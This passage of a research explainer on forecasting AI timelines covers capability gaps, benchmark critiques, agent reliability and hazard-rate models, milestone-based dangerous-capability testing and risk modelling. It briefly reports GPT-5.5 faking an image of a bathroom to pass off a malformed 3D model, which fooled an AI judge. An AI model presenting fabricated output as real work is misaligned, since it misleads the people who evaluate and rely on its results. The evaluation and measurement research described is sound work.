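- **Feedback loops (14 months longer):** Schwarz doubts that skill at long projects with automatic tests will carry over to projects without them. If a project takes a person six months, he finds it hard to imagine researchers training an AI to do it in much less time, because they may need that long to create examples or check the results.
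- **Other gaps (10 months longer):** The leading candidate is teamwork among agents, which must decide what to try first, who does which part and how to put the results together.
- **Engineering complexity (8 months longer):** Lifland and Jurkovic treated larger codebases as more of the same difficulty. FutureSearch thought that large changes might need a new kind of training, with artificial examples that would take time to produce.
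- **Cost and speed (7 months longer):** The other forecasters relied on an estimate that the price of a given level of performance fell about 50-fold a year. FutureSearch expected about tenfold.

The forecasters had the most data on the time horizon, and FutureSearch's estimate for it was about four months shorter than the others' average. So almost all of the disagreement comes from gaps where they had little data or doubted that a trend would last.

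Schwarz's argument about feedback more strongly supports some delay than a delay of 18 months specifically. Many people could create or check examples of six-month projects at the same time, so a round of training need not take much longer than six months. The delay would reach 18 months only if developers needed about three such rounds or ran into some other obstacle.

### Objections to the benchmark and the model

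In mid-2025 a computational physicist published a detailed critique of the forecast and its code, including the RE-Bench curve. As with METR's time horizons, it is hard to tell from early data where a logistic curve will level off. When the physicist fitted the ceiling to the data, the curve leveled off close to the scores AI had already reached, so AI never reached the saturation score of 1.5. Lifland and Jurkovic had assumed a ceiling of about 2. They reported that changing it by 0.25 moved the saturation date by only around half a year, but both values they tried were above 1.5, and with a ceiling of 1.4 AI would never reach saturation.

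Lifland and Daniel Kokotajlo, who leads the AI Futures Project (the group behind *AI 2027*), replied that a ceiling near 0.5 made no sense when the reference solutions already scored 1. That seems right, but the forecast date then depends on a judgement about the ceiling as well as on past scores.

The physicist also found that the simulation never used the fitted curve. The code instead used the range of saturation dates each forecaster had entered, and most of Jurkovic's range was earlier than the curve suggested. Lifland and Kokotajlo defended adjusting the curve by judgement but agreed that the document should have made this clearer. They also agreed that it might be better to drop RE-Bench, since it was partly left over from a version of the model they had built before METR published its time horizons.

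Another objection was that the simulation restarted at saturation with a newly guessed time horizon and doubling time, which didn't always fit the earlier trend. With Lifland's median figures, progress seemed to stop for almost two years and then resume. The reply accepted this analysis too, and the AI Futures Project paid the critic $500 for finding the errors.

They disagreed about whether anyone should publish a forecast with so many untested parts. The physicist argued that each added part makes a model easier to fit to a conclusion its designers already hold, and that nobody can check guesses about a technology that doesn't exist. Lifland accepted that the number of freely chosen values was a reason for distrust. But he thought that leaving out important factors for lack of data would make the forecast worse, and that publishing the guesses let other people replace them. He and Kokotajlo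 still considered a superhuman coder by 2027 a serious possibility.

Both have a point. FutureSearch used the model the way Lifland had in mind, and traced a disagreement of several years to four rows of a table. But the output looks precise, which can hide how little measurement went into it. Removing the assumed speedup from Lifland's original simulation delays the median by about four years, as much as replacing his gap estimates with FutureSearch's. The result is best read as the organised opinions of three forecasters, with METR's trend as the main data.

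### When new gaps appear

A list of gaps can also be too short, because developers may not notice some problems while systems are failing for more obvious reasons. For example, until an agent can work alone for a month, its developers won't learn much about whether it keeps to the original goal in the fourth week.

The RE-Bench paper named four kinds of gap, and Lifland and Jurkovic added two more: specialisation, and cost and speed. A colleague of theirs at the AI Futures Project has since suggested that the bottleneck could be whether AI systems have good enough judgement and are reliable enough for a company to leave the coding to them. The April 2025 table of gaps had no separate row for this problem.

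The forecasters tried to allow for such surprises with the "other gaps" row, but their medians for it ranged from 3 to 14.7 months. Lifland also set his overall forecast two years after the model's date, and his later, more careful model supports that adjustment.

The delay from an overlooked gap depends on when the gap appears. With Lifland's figures, adding a gap that would take 12 months to close at the 2024 pace delays the superhuman coder by about six calendar months, because AI is by then speeding up research. If AI needs the missing skill to speed up research, the delay will be closer to the full 12 months.

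Progress on one gap can shrink others, so new problems don't always add time. Lifland allowed only 1.4 months for parallel projects because he expected a system that could handle long tasks and large codebases to have most of the necessary skills already.

### Gaps in series and in parallel

Suppose developers must close three gaps that take 6, 9 and 12 months. If they must close each gap before starting on the next, the total is 27 months. If they can work on all three at once, the total is at least 12 months, and could be longer because the projects may compete for the same researchers and computing power.

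Uncertainty also makes the parallel case longer, because the slowest project sets the total time and at least one of several often overruns. Suppose the 80% range for each gap runs from a third of its median to three times the median. If the gaps are independent, the median time to close all three in parallel rises from 12 to about 18 months, and the chance of closing them within 12 months is 25%. In series, the median rises from 27 to about 33 months. If the same causes delay all three gaps by the same factor, the medians go back to 12 and 27 months.

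Lifland and Jurkovic put the gaps in sequence. They defined each milestone as everything in the previous one plus something harder, so no milestone can be reached before the one above it in the table. Developers can still work on several gaps at once, so the estimate for each gap should include only the time that remains after the earlier ones are closed.

Lifland made that subtraction for feedback loops by keeping only 10–50% of the difficulty. A forecaster who instead estimates how long each gap would take to close from today, then adds up the estimates, will get a date that is too late. In Lifland's case, the longest gap is 18 months and the sum is 42.5 months, so the forecast depends heavily on which question the forecaster asked about each gap.

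For any two gaps, the forecaster can ask whether developers need to close one before starting on the other. One team at a company can collect examples of work in large codebases while another trains models on vague instructions. But the company can't train or test an agent on unsupervised month-long projects until the agent can work for a month at all.

### What replaced the method

In December 2025, the AI Futures Project published a new model for forecasting when AI will reach several milestones, the main one being the Automated Coder. The project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) describes this as the point when an AI company would rather lay off all its human software engineers than stop using AI for software engineering. To estimate when that will happen, the forecasters extend METR's time horizon and judge how long a horizon an Automated Coder would need. The model uses neither RE-Bench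 nor a list of gaps, so that one judgement has to cover everything that used to be in the table.

In May 2025 Lifland had preferred to list the gaps, because he found modeling them explicitly more useful than raising the required horizon to allow for them. The new model covers what drives progress in more detail, including staff, computing power for experiments, and diminishing returns. With Lifland's median settings, it puts the superhuman coder in December 2031. The project's earlier method of extending time horizons had given January 2027 if each doubling got easier, and September 2028 if it didn't.

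The latest of these dates is five years after the earliest. About two of those years come from a lower estimate of how much AI speeds up research before it can do all the coding, and part of that change corrected an error in the old code. Accounting for the computing power that experiments need added about a year, and expecting slower growth in computing power and staff added about another. Changes to other estimates, mostly about time horizons, added roughly one more year.

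In April 2026 Kokotajlo moved his median for the Automated Coder from late 2029 to mid-2028, and Lifland moved his earlier by a similar amount. The *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* lists the switch to METR's revised time horizons as one reason.

Later in 2026 the project changed its preferred starting point, because nobody knew what time horizon an Automated Coder would need, or whether any finite horizon would be enough. The forecasters now give the most weight to "coding uplift", the factor by which AI speeds up software engineers at AI companies. An uplift of 1 means no effect, so they extend the trend in uplift minus 1. In the simplest version, the waiting time is

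$$t = d\,\log_2\frac{u_{\text{AC}}-1}{u_{\text{now}}-1}$$

where $d$ is the doubling time, $u_{\text{now}}$ is today's uplift and $u_{\text{AC}}$ is the uplift from an Automated Coder. Kokotajlo's medians are a doubling time of 5 months, an uplift of 2 now and an uplift of 20 at the milestone. That requires 4.25 doublings, or about 21 months.

Uplift is measured on the real job, so it already reflects many of the gaps that benchmarks leave out, but people disagree about its present value. Anthropic employees' estimates averaged about 4 in an April 2026 survey, which would shorten the wait to 13 months. Kokotajlo's lower bound of about 1.04, which comes from a METR experiment that METR thinks understated the effect, would lengthen the wait to 44 months. Better measurements of engineers' work could narrow that range, but measuring a gap in a future system is much harder.

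### Separate tasks and whole projects

Outside AI research, two benchmarks roughly indicate the size of the gaps. OpenAI's GDPval (2025) contains self-contained tasks from 44 occupations, such as writing a legal brief. Professionals based the tasks on their own work, and other professionals compare an AI system's result with a human's without knowing which is which. When OpenAI released GPT-5.2 in December 2025, it reported that the model's work was at least as good as the human's in 70.9% of comparisons.

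Mazeika, Gatti and colleagues (2025) built the Remote Labor Index from whole freelance projects, such as animating an advertisement or drawing up a floor plan. According to Scale Labs' *Remote Labor Index (RLI)*, its 240 projects come from 358 freelancers on the platform Upwork and took people a median of 11.5 hours. An AI system receives the client's brief and files, and human judges decide whether a reasonable client would accept the result as at least as good as the freelancer's. GPT-5.2 succeeded on 2.5% of the projects.

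The 68-point difference reflects the kinds of work in each benchmark as well as the gap between tasks and projects. The index has many projects in 3D design, video and audio, where AI is weaker, while GDPval has more documents and spreadsheets. The index also excludes freelance projects that require talking with the client. Brand and Burnham (2026), in *What do “economic value” benchmarks tell us?*, conclude that the tasks in both benchmarks are so well defined and self-contained that even high scores would not show that AI could automate a whole profession.

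The newest published scores on the index are much higher. The Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation* gives 15.8% for Claude Fable 5, 8.3% for Claude Opus 4.8 and 6.3% for GPT-5.5. The Decoder's *AI agents can now complete 16 percent of freelance jobs* gives Fable 5 a slightly higher score of 16.1%, because evaluators had scored only 218 projects before the US government restricted access to the model. If Fable 5 had failed all the remaining projects, it would still have scored 14.6%.

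Part of the improvement came from a better set-up. The center gave the three new models more than 30 professional programs, up to 24 hours for each project, and a second agent to criticise the work before submission. It also capped spending at $150 per project for Fable 5 and $50 for the others.

A forecaster can turn a difference in scores into a delay by estimating when AI will match, on the harder test, the score it has already achieved on the easier one. The best score on the index rose from 2.5% to 15.8% in about eight months. If the log-odds of success keep rising at that pace, the best score will reach 70.9% around April 2027, about 16 months after GPT-5.2 reached that score on GDPval. This estimate of the gap is rough because it rests on only two data points and the set-up changed between them.

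Jurkovic used the same approach for feedback loops. He compared METR's tidier software tasks with its messier ones, which have less clear goals and feedback. AI reached the same success rate on the messier tasks 15 months later for tasks of under an hour, and 7 months later for longer tasks. He put the gap at only 3 months, partly because he expected systems that could do very long projects to have closed about half of it already.

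The index also casts doubt on treating the time horizon as the main gap for work other than coding. In Lifland's coding forecast, the time horizon accounts for 18 of the 42.5 months. But across the index's projects, the Center for AI Safety found that AI's success rate was no lower on those that take people longer, and may have been slightly higher. Models could finish in minutes some digital art that would take a person hours, but failed at transcribing music, which a skilled person does quickly. Someone forecasting freelance design would do better to list the software a designer uses and estimate how well AI can operate each program.

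A company can also test AI on its own work. In *We tried to automate Epoch*, Hong, Burnham and Bye (2026) gave AI systems tasks that Epoch AI does regularly, including graphic design and planning research. The systems had to find the relevant context and use the necessary tools. Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra led with an average of 65% on the scoring criteria. Work can meet most of the criteria and still be unusable, so this score isn't the share of tasks they finished.

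### How much AI research AI does

AI companies can see the gaps in their own research better than anyone else, and some have begun to publish measurements. Anthropic's R&D Automation Index estimates the share of the company's AI research and development that Claude "leads", with people supervising. In September 2026 Anthropic reported that the share had risen from under 1% in February to 26% in August.

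In the same month, OpenAI announced that it had built an "automated research intern". Its *Research acceleration* defines this as a system that can do well-defined research tasks that would take a skilled researcher a few days, while people direct the work and set priorities. The news site Help Net Security reported that people still had to intervene in over half of the four-to-eight-hour tasks that the agents completed successfully. Under OpenAI's definition, its human researchers still handle two of the hardest gaps, vague goals and choosing what to work on.

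Both companies chose their own definitions and measured themselves, and both benefit from appearing to lead. Anthropic also used its own models to make the ratings, and AI raters can be too lenient. On the Remote Labor Index, an AI judge that the Center for AI Safety had calibrated on older models passed 17.9% of GPT-5.5's projects, while human judges passed only 6.3%. The AI judge missed problems that a person would find by opening the files. In one project, GPT-5.5 used an image generator to fake a picture of a bathroom, while its actual 3D model was malformed. If AI raters make similar mistakes about research, the share of research that AI leads could appear to grow faster than it does.

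Even an accurate share would not show how much faster research is going. If AI did 26% of the work instantly and the rest took as long as before, research would go only 1.35 times as fast. The true speedup could be smaller if people have to check AI's work, or larger if AI also helps with the other 74%.

METR estimates that by autumn 2026 Anthropic was improving its models about twice as fast as before, which is more independent evidence. In Lifland's original model, progress reaches twice its 2024 pace when developers have closed about 41% of the total gap between RE-Bench and the superhuman coder. But METR's plausible range for the speedup, from 1.3 to 3 times, corresponds to closing between 12% and 69% of the gap.

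## Working out success on a long task from success on its steps

In the invented accounts example, an AI system succeeds at the five tasks of closing a small firm's books 98%, 95%, 80%, 93% and 97% of the time. If the accounts are correct only when all five tasks succeed, the chance of correct accounts is the product of those rates:

$$0.98 \times 0.95 \times 0.80 \times 0.93 \times 0.97 = 0.67$$

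The five rates average 93%, yet the firm would get correct accounts in only 67% of months. If the system detected every mistake and could try each task a second time, the figure would rise to 95%, just enough to meet a standard of 19 months in 20. A forecaster choosing between 67% and 95% has to know whether failures at different tasks tend to coincide, and what the system does after it fails.

### When the rates multiply

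The product is exact if each rate is the chance of success given that the earlier tasks succeeded. A tester can measure this for reconciliation by giving the system correctly recorded transactions. If the tester measures each task over ordinary months, including months when an earlier task went wrong, the rates give only a range for the answer. If every failure falls in a month when reconciliation also fails, the accounts are correct 80% of the time, which is the success rate for reconciliation alone. If no two failures fall in the same month, the chance of a failure is the sum of the five failure rates, 37%, and the accounts are correct 63% of the time.

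The range of possible success rates is much wider for longer jobs. If a job has 20 tasks with a 95% success rate each, multiplying the rates gives 36%, but the success rate for the whole job could be anywhere from 0% to 95%.

A long chain of steps also magnifies small improvements in the success rate on each step. If a job has 100 steps and the success rate on each is 97%, the whole job succeeds 5% of the time. At 99% per step it succeeds 37% of the time, and at 99.7% it succeeds 74% of the time. Højmark, Pimpale and colleagues (2024), in *Analyzing Probabilistic Methods for Evaluating Agent Capabilities*, point out that such jumps can look like a new ability suddenly appearing. A forecaster who tracks only completed jobs would see almost none of the steady progress on the steps until late.

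### Retries

If a system has a success rate of $p$ and can retry once after a failure, its overall chance of success is $1-(1-p)^2$, assuming the two tries are independent. For reconciliation, a retry raises the success rate from 80% to 96%. Doing the same for all five tasks gives the 95%.

That calculation assumes that the system, or some automatic check, catches every failure before the next task starts, and that a second try is as likely to succeed as the first. The table shows what happens to the accounts when either assumption fails.

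| Assumption | Correct accounts |
|---|---|
| No retries | 67% |
| One retry per task, with every mistake noticed | 95% |
| One retry per task, with half the mistakes noticed | 80% |
| One retry per task, with every mistake noticed, but 15% of months have books the system can never reconcile | 84% |

AI systems have improved at responding to failure. Kwa and colleagues read a sample of transcripts from failed attempts at METR's tasks. In 12 of its 31 failures, an early version of GPT-4 kept repeating an action that didn't work, whereas OpenAI's later model o1 did so in only 2 of 32. But o1 gave up too early in 16 of its failures, compared with 8 for GPT-4, and a system that gives up early gets little benefit from being allowed to retry. o1's failures were on harder tasks, so the two samples aren't strictly comparable.

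There is also good evidence that a model's repeated attempts at a task tend to have the same result. *Within-task hazards of AI agents* (Zhao, 2026) cites Drew Nguyen and William Fithian's re-analysis of METR's data, in which a model's attempts at a task either all succeeded or all failed in 83% of cases. If the attempts were independent, this would have happened only about 60% of the time. So a model that fails a task will probably fail it again.

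An average success rate hides how much success varies between tasks. In an example from *A Hierarchical Statistical Framework for Evaluating Agent Reliability* (2026), an agent succeeds 20% of the time on three quarters of its tasks and 80% of the time on the rest, for an average of 35%. Someone who knew only the average would expect a retry to raise success to 58%. The retry would actually raise success to 51%, because most of the failures are on tasks where the agent usually fails.

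### The half-life model

A forecaster who can't list the steps of a task can still apply the product rule by treating every minute of work as a step. In May 2025, Toby Ord of the University of Oxford applied this idea to METR's results. Ord (2025), in *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?*, proposed that an AI agent has a constant hazard rate, so that its chance of failing in the next minute of skilled-human time stays the same throughout a task. The chance of finishing a task of length $t$ is then

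$$P(t) = 2^{-t/h}$$

where $h$ is the 50% time horizon. It works like the half-life of a radioactive substance. An agent with a horizon of one working day has a 50% chance of completing Monday's work and a 25% chance of completing both Monday's and Tuesday's. Doubling the length of any task squares the chance of success, and it makes no difference whether the forecaster counts an hour's work as one step or as six steps of ten minutes.

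With this model, a forecaster can calculate the horizon at any success rate from the 50% horizon. The horizon at success rate $p$ is the 50% horizon multiplied by $\ln p/\ln 0.5$, which is 0.322 for 80%, about a seventh for 90% and about a seventieth for 99%. Claude 3.7 Sonnet had a 50% horizon of 59 minutes, so its 80% horizon should have been 19 minutes. METR measured 15 minutes, which Ord considered close enough given the noise in the data. But Kwa and colleagues found that 80% horizons were four to six times shorter than 50% horizons. The model predicts a difference of only about three times, so agents fail at short tasks more often than a constant hazard rate implies.

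Under this model, if developers halve the hazard rate every seven months, the horizon at every success rate doubles every seven months. This matches the nearly equal doubling times that Kwa and colleagues measured, 207 days for the 50% horizon and 204 for the 80% horizon. For a task of fixed length, each halving of the hazard rate replaces the chance of success with its square root. The share of accounts that are correct would rise from 67% to 82%, then 91%, then 95%. These three halvings would take 21 months if AI improved as quickly at bookkeeping as at METR's software tasks. Under the most favourable assumptions, retrying each task once would achieve the same improvement immediately.

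On Ord's figures, the 99% horizon reaches a given task length about four years after the 50% horizon does. If horizons double every 3.6 months, as reported more recently, the delay would be just under two years.

Ord noticed that people didn't fit the model. METR's human testers completed about 50% of hour-and-a-half tasks. At a constant hazard rate they would have completed 6% of twelve-hour tasks, but they completed more than 20%. This might be because people are better at correcting earlier mistakes, or because the testers differed in skill and the strongest accounted for most of the successes on long tasks.

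### Falling hazard rates

In January 2026 Hamilton (2026) fitted METR's data with the Weibull distribution, which allows the hazard rate to change during a task:

$$P(t) = e^{-(t/\lambda)^{\kappa}}$$

Here $\lambda$ sets the overall scale of the hazard rate, and $\kappa$ determines whether the rate falls as the task goes on ($\kappa$ below 1), stays constant ($\kappa$ equal to 1) or rises ($\kappa$ above 1). Hamilton estimated that $\kappa$ was below 1 for every model, between 0.6 and 0.9 for the strongest models, and about 0.37 for people. The range for the strongest models also fits METR's results, in which the 50% horizon is four to six times the 80% horizon, because those ratios correspond to a $\kappa$ between 0.82 and 0.63. Better models had much lower hazard rates overall, but their $\kappa$ was no closer to the human value.

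Ord accepted the correction in *Hazard Rates for AI Agents Decline as a Task Goes On* (February 2026), writing that agents probably have no half-life after all and putting their $\kappa$ at about 0.6. For an agent with a 50% horizon of ten hours, a constant hazard rate gives an 80% horizon of 3 hours 13 minutes and a 99% horizon of about 9 minutes. With a $\kappa$ of 0.6, those figures drop to an hour and a half and about 30 seconds. But the agent does better on long tasks, completing 20% of forty-hour tasks instead of the 6% predicted by a constant hazard rate.

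METR's curve fits about as well as the Weibull. Hamilton compared them on 14 language models, and each fit seven of them better. The curves are nearly the same at middling success rates but differ at very high and very low ones. Ord reports that the 99% horizon is a twentieth as long under the Weibull as under METR's curve, and he calls 99% horizons deeply uncertain. Hamilton estimates that it would take well over 10,000 tasks to tell the curves apart where failures are as rare as one in 10,000. A forecaster who needs 99% reliability can't depend on either curve, and would learn more by running the actual task a few hundred times.

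### Two groups of tasks

A falling hazard rate may mean that an agent becomes less likely to fail as it works, perhaps because the early steps are the hardest or because it learns from its mistakes. A mixture of easy and hard tasks can also produce a falling rate, even if the rate is constant within each task. Ord mentioned this possibility in a footnote in 2025, and Zhao worked it out in detail in November 2026.

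Suppose half of all tasks are easy and half are hard. The agent has a 90% chance of getting through each hour of an easy task and a 50% chance of getting through each hour of a hard one.

| Length of task | Success on easy tasks | Success on hard tasks | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 hour | 90% | 50% | 70% |
| 2 hours | 81% | 25% | 53% |
| 3 hours | 73% | 13% | 43% |
| 4 hours | 66% | 6% | 36% |
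| 8 hours | 43% | 0.4% | 22% |

Judging by the averages alone, the agent fails 30% of the time in the first hour, 24% in the second, 19% in the third and 16% in the fourth. The hazard rate appears to fall only because almost all the successes on longer tasks come from the easy group.

Suppose instead that all tasks are equally difficult, and that the agent's chance of failing on each one falls from 30% in the first hour to 16% in the fourth. The averages would be the same, so a curve of average success against task length can't distinguish between the two cases, however much data it contains.

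Running an agent more than once on each task can help show whether four-hour tasks are all alike or a mix of easy and hard ones. Suppose the agent succeeds on 36% of attempts overall. If the tasks are all alike, two attempts at the same task both succeed 13% of the time (36% squared). If half are easy and half are hard, both attempts succeed 22% of the time, because an agent that succeeds once is probably working on an easy task and so is more likely to succeed again.

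The 22% is also the average success rate on eight-hour tasks. At a constant hazard rate, two attempts at a four-hour task are as likely to both succeed as one attempt at an eight-hour task from the same group. A researcher can therefore test whether the hazard rate is constant without knowing which tasks are easy. The researcher measures how often two attempts at the same task both succeed, then finds the task length at which single attempts succeed equally often. The hazard rate is constant if that length is twice the original, falls during a task if it is more than twice, and rises if it is less. In the case where all tasks are alike, the 13% matches the success rate of single attempts at tasks of about 13 hours, so the test correctly detects a falling rate.

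Zhao applied a version of this test to METR's data, using AI assistants for much of the mathematics and checking the results afterwards. Zhao found no clear evidence of a falling hazard rate for any model. For GPT-5, in METR's older set of tasks, two successes at a given task length were about as likely as one success at 1.2 times that length. A constant hazard rate would make that factor two, so the lower figure points to a rising rate. The 95% intervals for all five of the strongest models in that set were below two. Zhao also cites a separate analysis of how often four attempts all succeed. The horizon for four successes was about 2.3 or 2.4 times shorter than the horizon for one, while a constant hazard rate would make it four times shorter.

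The case for a rising rate is weaker than the case against inferring a falling one from the curve. In METR's newer data, only three of the five strong models that Zhao could test in the same way had intervals below two. When Zhao used only tasks that METR had timed people on, none of the ten did. The method assumes that the mix of easy and hard tasks is the same at every length, and that nothing outside the task, such as a faulty server, makes two attempts fail together. It also treats a short task as the beginning of a longer one. The results would look the same if long tasks were harder than their length suggests. Researchers could settle the question by testing agents repeatedly on shorter and longer versions of the same tasks.

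The difference between tasks is the more useful finding to a forecaster. In the example, the average success rate on four-hour tasks is 36%, but the right forecast is 66% for an easy task and 6% for a hard one. Ten trial runs on a similar task would usually show whether a task is easy or hard, and would improve the forecast more than a better-fitting curve would.

### Testing each milestone

Multiplication can also produce an estimate for a task that an agent has never completed. Mary Phuong and colleagues at Google DeepMind used it this way in *Evaluating Frontier Models for Dangerous Capabilities* (2024). They tested agents on tasks related to acquiring resources and running without human control, at which the agents of the time almost always failed. When an agent never completed a task, the researchers divided it into milestones and started the agent at each one from a prepared state,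 as if it had already done everything before. Apart from some Bayesian adjustments, their estimate for the whole task was

$$P = P(M_1)\prod_{i=1}^{n-1}P(M_{i+1}\mid M_i)$$

where $P(M_{i+1}\mid M_i)$ is the chance of reaching milestone $i+1$ from milestone $i$, and $n$ is the number of milestones.

The method makes better use of a limited number of runs. Højmark and colleagues give an example in a longer account of their work, *Analyzing DeepMind's Probabilistic Methods for Evaluating Agent Capabilities*. A task has two milestones, and the agent reaches each of them one time in 20, so it completes the task one time in 400. In 100 complete runs, the agent would probably never succeed, and about 95 of the runs would end before it tried the second milestone. Testing each milestone 100 times costs about the same and should yield about five successes at each. In simulations, the variance of the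 resulting estimate was 9.5 times lower than with complete runs.

Højmark and colleagues tested the method on ten tasks that agents could sometimes complete and in which each step depended on the last. They ran each task 100 times from start to finish and tested each milestone 100 times. When they counted a complete run as successful only if the agent had submitted every intermediate answer in the right order, the true success rate was outside the 97.5% confidence interval for only one task. When they counted any run with the right final answer, the true rate was outside the interval for seven of the ten tasks, and the milestone method consistently underestimated it.

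The agents had found solutions that the milestones didn't allow for. One solved a problem in marathons per hour when the researchers expected kilometres per hour. Others guessed an intermediate answer or skipped it. Even a modest shortcut can make the estimate noticeably too low. If an agent reaches each of three milestones half the time, the method gives a success rate of 12.5%. If the agent also finds a way around the second milestone half the times it misses it, the true rate is 18.75%.

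The prepared states can cause errors too. On one of the ten tasks, only seven of 100 attempts reached the first milestone, and the work in those seven was poor. The researchers' estimate for the whole task was too low when they continued from those attempts, and too high when they continued from a solution written by a person (4.3%, compared with a true rate of 1%). A forecaster would get the most reliable results from tasks like Phuong and colleagues' Bitcoin wallet task, in which the agent must download the software, create the wallet and generate an address in that order.

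Phuong and colleagues used another method for milestones that an agent never reached. The agent generated several possible next actions, and an expert picked the first one that would help. The less likely the chosen action, the more the estimate of unaided success dropped. Even choosing the most likely action halved the estimate, so ten trivial steps would reduce it to less than one in 1,000. Højmark and colleagues found that these estimates had little correlation with true success rates.

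### What forty failures can prove

Two of Google's Gemini models each failed all ten attempts at every milestone of "Implement paper", a four-milestone task that Phuong and colleagues used. The researchers reported an upper limit of less than one in 2,700 on the chance that a single run would complete the task.

But an agent in real use may get many attempts. In *Clean Sheets and Checkpoints*, Yanambaka Venkata, McBride and colleagues (2026) used the same forty failures to ask how many attempts an agent could make with its chance of completing the task still below 1%. An agent with an 8.8% chance of success at each milestone would fail all forty tests 2.5% of the time, so forty failures can't rule out an agent that good at 97.5% confidence.

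The answer depends on whether the agent keeps its progress when it fails. If every failure sends it back to the beginning, it needs four successes in a row, and the forty failures cover 169 attempts (185 with a computer-assisted proof), where each attempt is one try at one milestone. If the agent keeps its progress, it needs only four successes in total, and the same forty failures cover 10 attempts. With an 8.8% chance of success on each attempt, an agent that kept its progress would complete the task within 100 attempts 98% of the time.

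The number of tests needed differs even more. To show that an agent has less than a one in 10,000 chance of finishing a four-milestone task in a million attempts, an evaluator would need about 1,200 tests without a success if the agent loses all its progress each time, and about 16 million if it keeps its progress. Evaluators therefore have to find out whether an agent can save its work before deciding how many tests to run.

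These guarantees hold only if the agent must pass through every milestone in order, and if its chance of success in use is never higher than in the tests. Højmark and colleagues found that the first condition can fail even on tasks chosen to satisfy it. The second fails if the agent learns from earlier attempts or gets help from a user. It also fails if the forecaster applies results from older models, such as the two Gemini models from 2023, to a newer one.

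### Step models in risk estimates

Researchers use the same chain of steps to estimate the risk of someone causing serious harm with AI's help. *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (Jackson, Raman and colleagues, 2026) traces the approach to a 1975 study of nuclear reactors for the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission. Its engineers split a possible accident into smaller events, gave each a probability and combined the probabilities. One of their tools was the event tree, which starts from an event such as a loss of coolant and branches wherever a safety system could work or fail. The probability of each path is the product of the probabilities of the events along it, each conditional on the events before it.

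For AI, the modeller divides a harmful scenario into steps and asks experts how likely a person using a particular AI system would be to complete each step, given that they had completed the one before. Nobody can measure this by experiment, so the modeller gives the experts a benchmark score, or examples of what a system with that score can do, to base their estimates on. Repeating the exercise with higher scores shows how the estimates change as AI improves.

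In an invented example, a scenario has three steps. For a system that scores 40% on the relevant benchmark, the experts put the chances of success at each step at 50%, 60% and 30%, which multiply to 9%. For a system that scores 60%, they give 60%, 70% and 50%, which multiply to 21%. If the benchmark trend reaches 60% in a year, the modeller would forecast a 21% risk at that date. The forecast depends on that trend and on the experts' judgement of how well the benchmark represents the real step.

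Errors in those judgements multiply as well. If the experts' probabilities are one and a half times too high at each of four steps, the result is about five times too high. Jackson and colleagues list the difficulty of getting well-calibrated probabilities from experts as one of the main limits of these models. They also criticise simpler cybersecurity models that treat the factors as independent. If one ability helps with several steps, a person whose AI system gets them through the first step is more likely to get through the others. A modeller can represent this dependence with a Bayesian network, a diagram of which events affect which, with a probability for each combination. The network also makes it easier to revise the estimate when new test results arrive.

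A more basic problem is that the method assumes people can list in advance the ways things might go wrong. Jackson and colleagues argue that this works for reactors, whose parts are well understood, but not for general-purpose AI in open-ended settings. Leaving out a route to the outcome makes the estimate too low, as it did in the milestone experiments, and a risk model with this error makes AI look safer than it is.

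The product also gives the chance of success for only a single attempt. If each attempt has a 9% chance of success and the attempts are independent, the chance that at least one of ten succeeds is 61%. But if the same missing skill causes every failure, making ten attempts hardly raises the chance of success.

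## Reasoning from how the systems work

A forecaster can multiply success rates only where AI systems sometimes succeed. For tasks that no system can do, many forecasters reason from how the systems work. They usually argue that a job needs a certain ability, that present methods don't produce it, and that a method that does is a certain number of years away. For example, *Unsolved research problems on the road to AGI*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, lists hierarchical planning, continual learning, learning from video, data efficiency, generalization and reliability as problems on which language models have made no progress. On this view, the time until AGI depends on how long it takes to solve all six.

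People who do a job know best whether it needs a particular ability or whether a workaround would do. Tests of current systems can show that the ability is missing, but not whether present methods would produce it with more data and computing power. The estimate of when systems will gain the ability is usually the weakest part of such an argument, because nobody knows how long an unsolved problem will take to solve. The date can be wrong by a decade even if the argument correctly identifies what is missing.

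### Learning on the job

The most discussed missing ability is continual learning, which means learning from experience after training ends. A language model stores what it has learned in its weights, the numbers that training adjusts, and these normally stay fixed while people use it. As Transformer's *Teaching AI to learn* explains, telling a chatbot that it did well doesn't change its weights. (Hendrycks and colleagues gave GPT-5 a zero for memory storage because of a similar weakness.)

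Dwarkesh Patel, who interviews AI researchers, made this argument in an essay for the Dwarkesh Podcast (2025). He had spent perhaps a hundred hours getting language models to tidy transcripts, choose clips and help write essays. He rated their work five out of ten, and they did not retain his feedback between sessions. His human editors had improved by noticing many small things about what he and his audience liked. He doubts that written instructions can replace this kind of learning. He compares it to teaching the saxophone by giving each student one attempt, then handing notes on the mistakes to the next student.

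In June 2025 Patel gave 2028 as his even-odds date for AI that can do a small business's taxes from start to finish, including chasing missing invoices, and 2032 for AI that learns any white-collar job as easily as a person does. In *Thoughts on AI progress (Dec 2025)*, he expected companies to release early versions of continual learning within a year, but thought human-level continual learning might take another five to ten years. He also pointed out that AI companies were paying for practice environments that teach models to use a browser or build a financial model in Excel, which he thought would be pointless if models were about to learn such things by themselves. This spending is some evidence that the companies didn't expect the ability within months, but a company that expected it in three years would still want to sell a model that can use Excel now.

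In October 2025, Andrej Karpathy, a co-founder of OpenAI, told the Dwarkesh Podcast that AGI was still a decade away, and named continual learning as one of several missing abilities. At the time he called AI agents "slop", but two months later, according to Robert Wiblin, he had completely reversed that opinion. His new view of how useful agents already were doesn't settle how long continual learning will take, but anyone who had based a forecast on his earlier description would have had to revise its starting point within weeks.

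Ryan Greenblatt, a researcher at the AI safety organisation Redwood Research, argued in reply to Patel's June essay that the difference between human and AI learning is one of degree. In his view, people learn at work mostly by noticing that something went well or badly and adjusting. Reinforcement learning can do the same, but AI systems are worse at judging their own work and need more examples. He thought both weaknesses were shrinking. He also doubted that the lack of continual learning was the main obstacle in most jobs. Software agents were then doing worse than people who had only three hours for a task, usually because the agents were confused or bad at acting on their own.

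A commenter on Patel's December essay, who co-wrote *AI 2027*, gave a different answer, arguing that research will go faster once AI does nearly all the coding. Five to fifteen years of remaining work might then take one to three, which implies a speedup of about five times. METR estimated a speedup of about two times for Anthropic in autumn 2026, which would reduce Patel's five to ten years to two and a half to five. Patel finds it implausible that automated researchers without a child's ability to learn could discover how to give machines that ability. The speedup may also be uneven. A commenter on a later post by Greenblatt suggests that AI mostly hastens the easy discoveries, so an advance due in 2029 might come in 2028, while one due in 2035 would come hardly any sooner.

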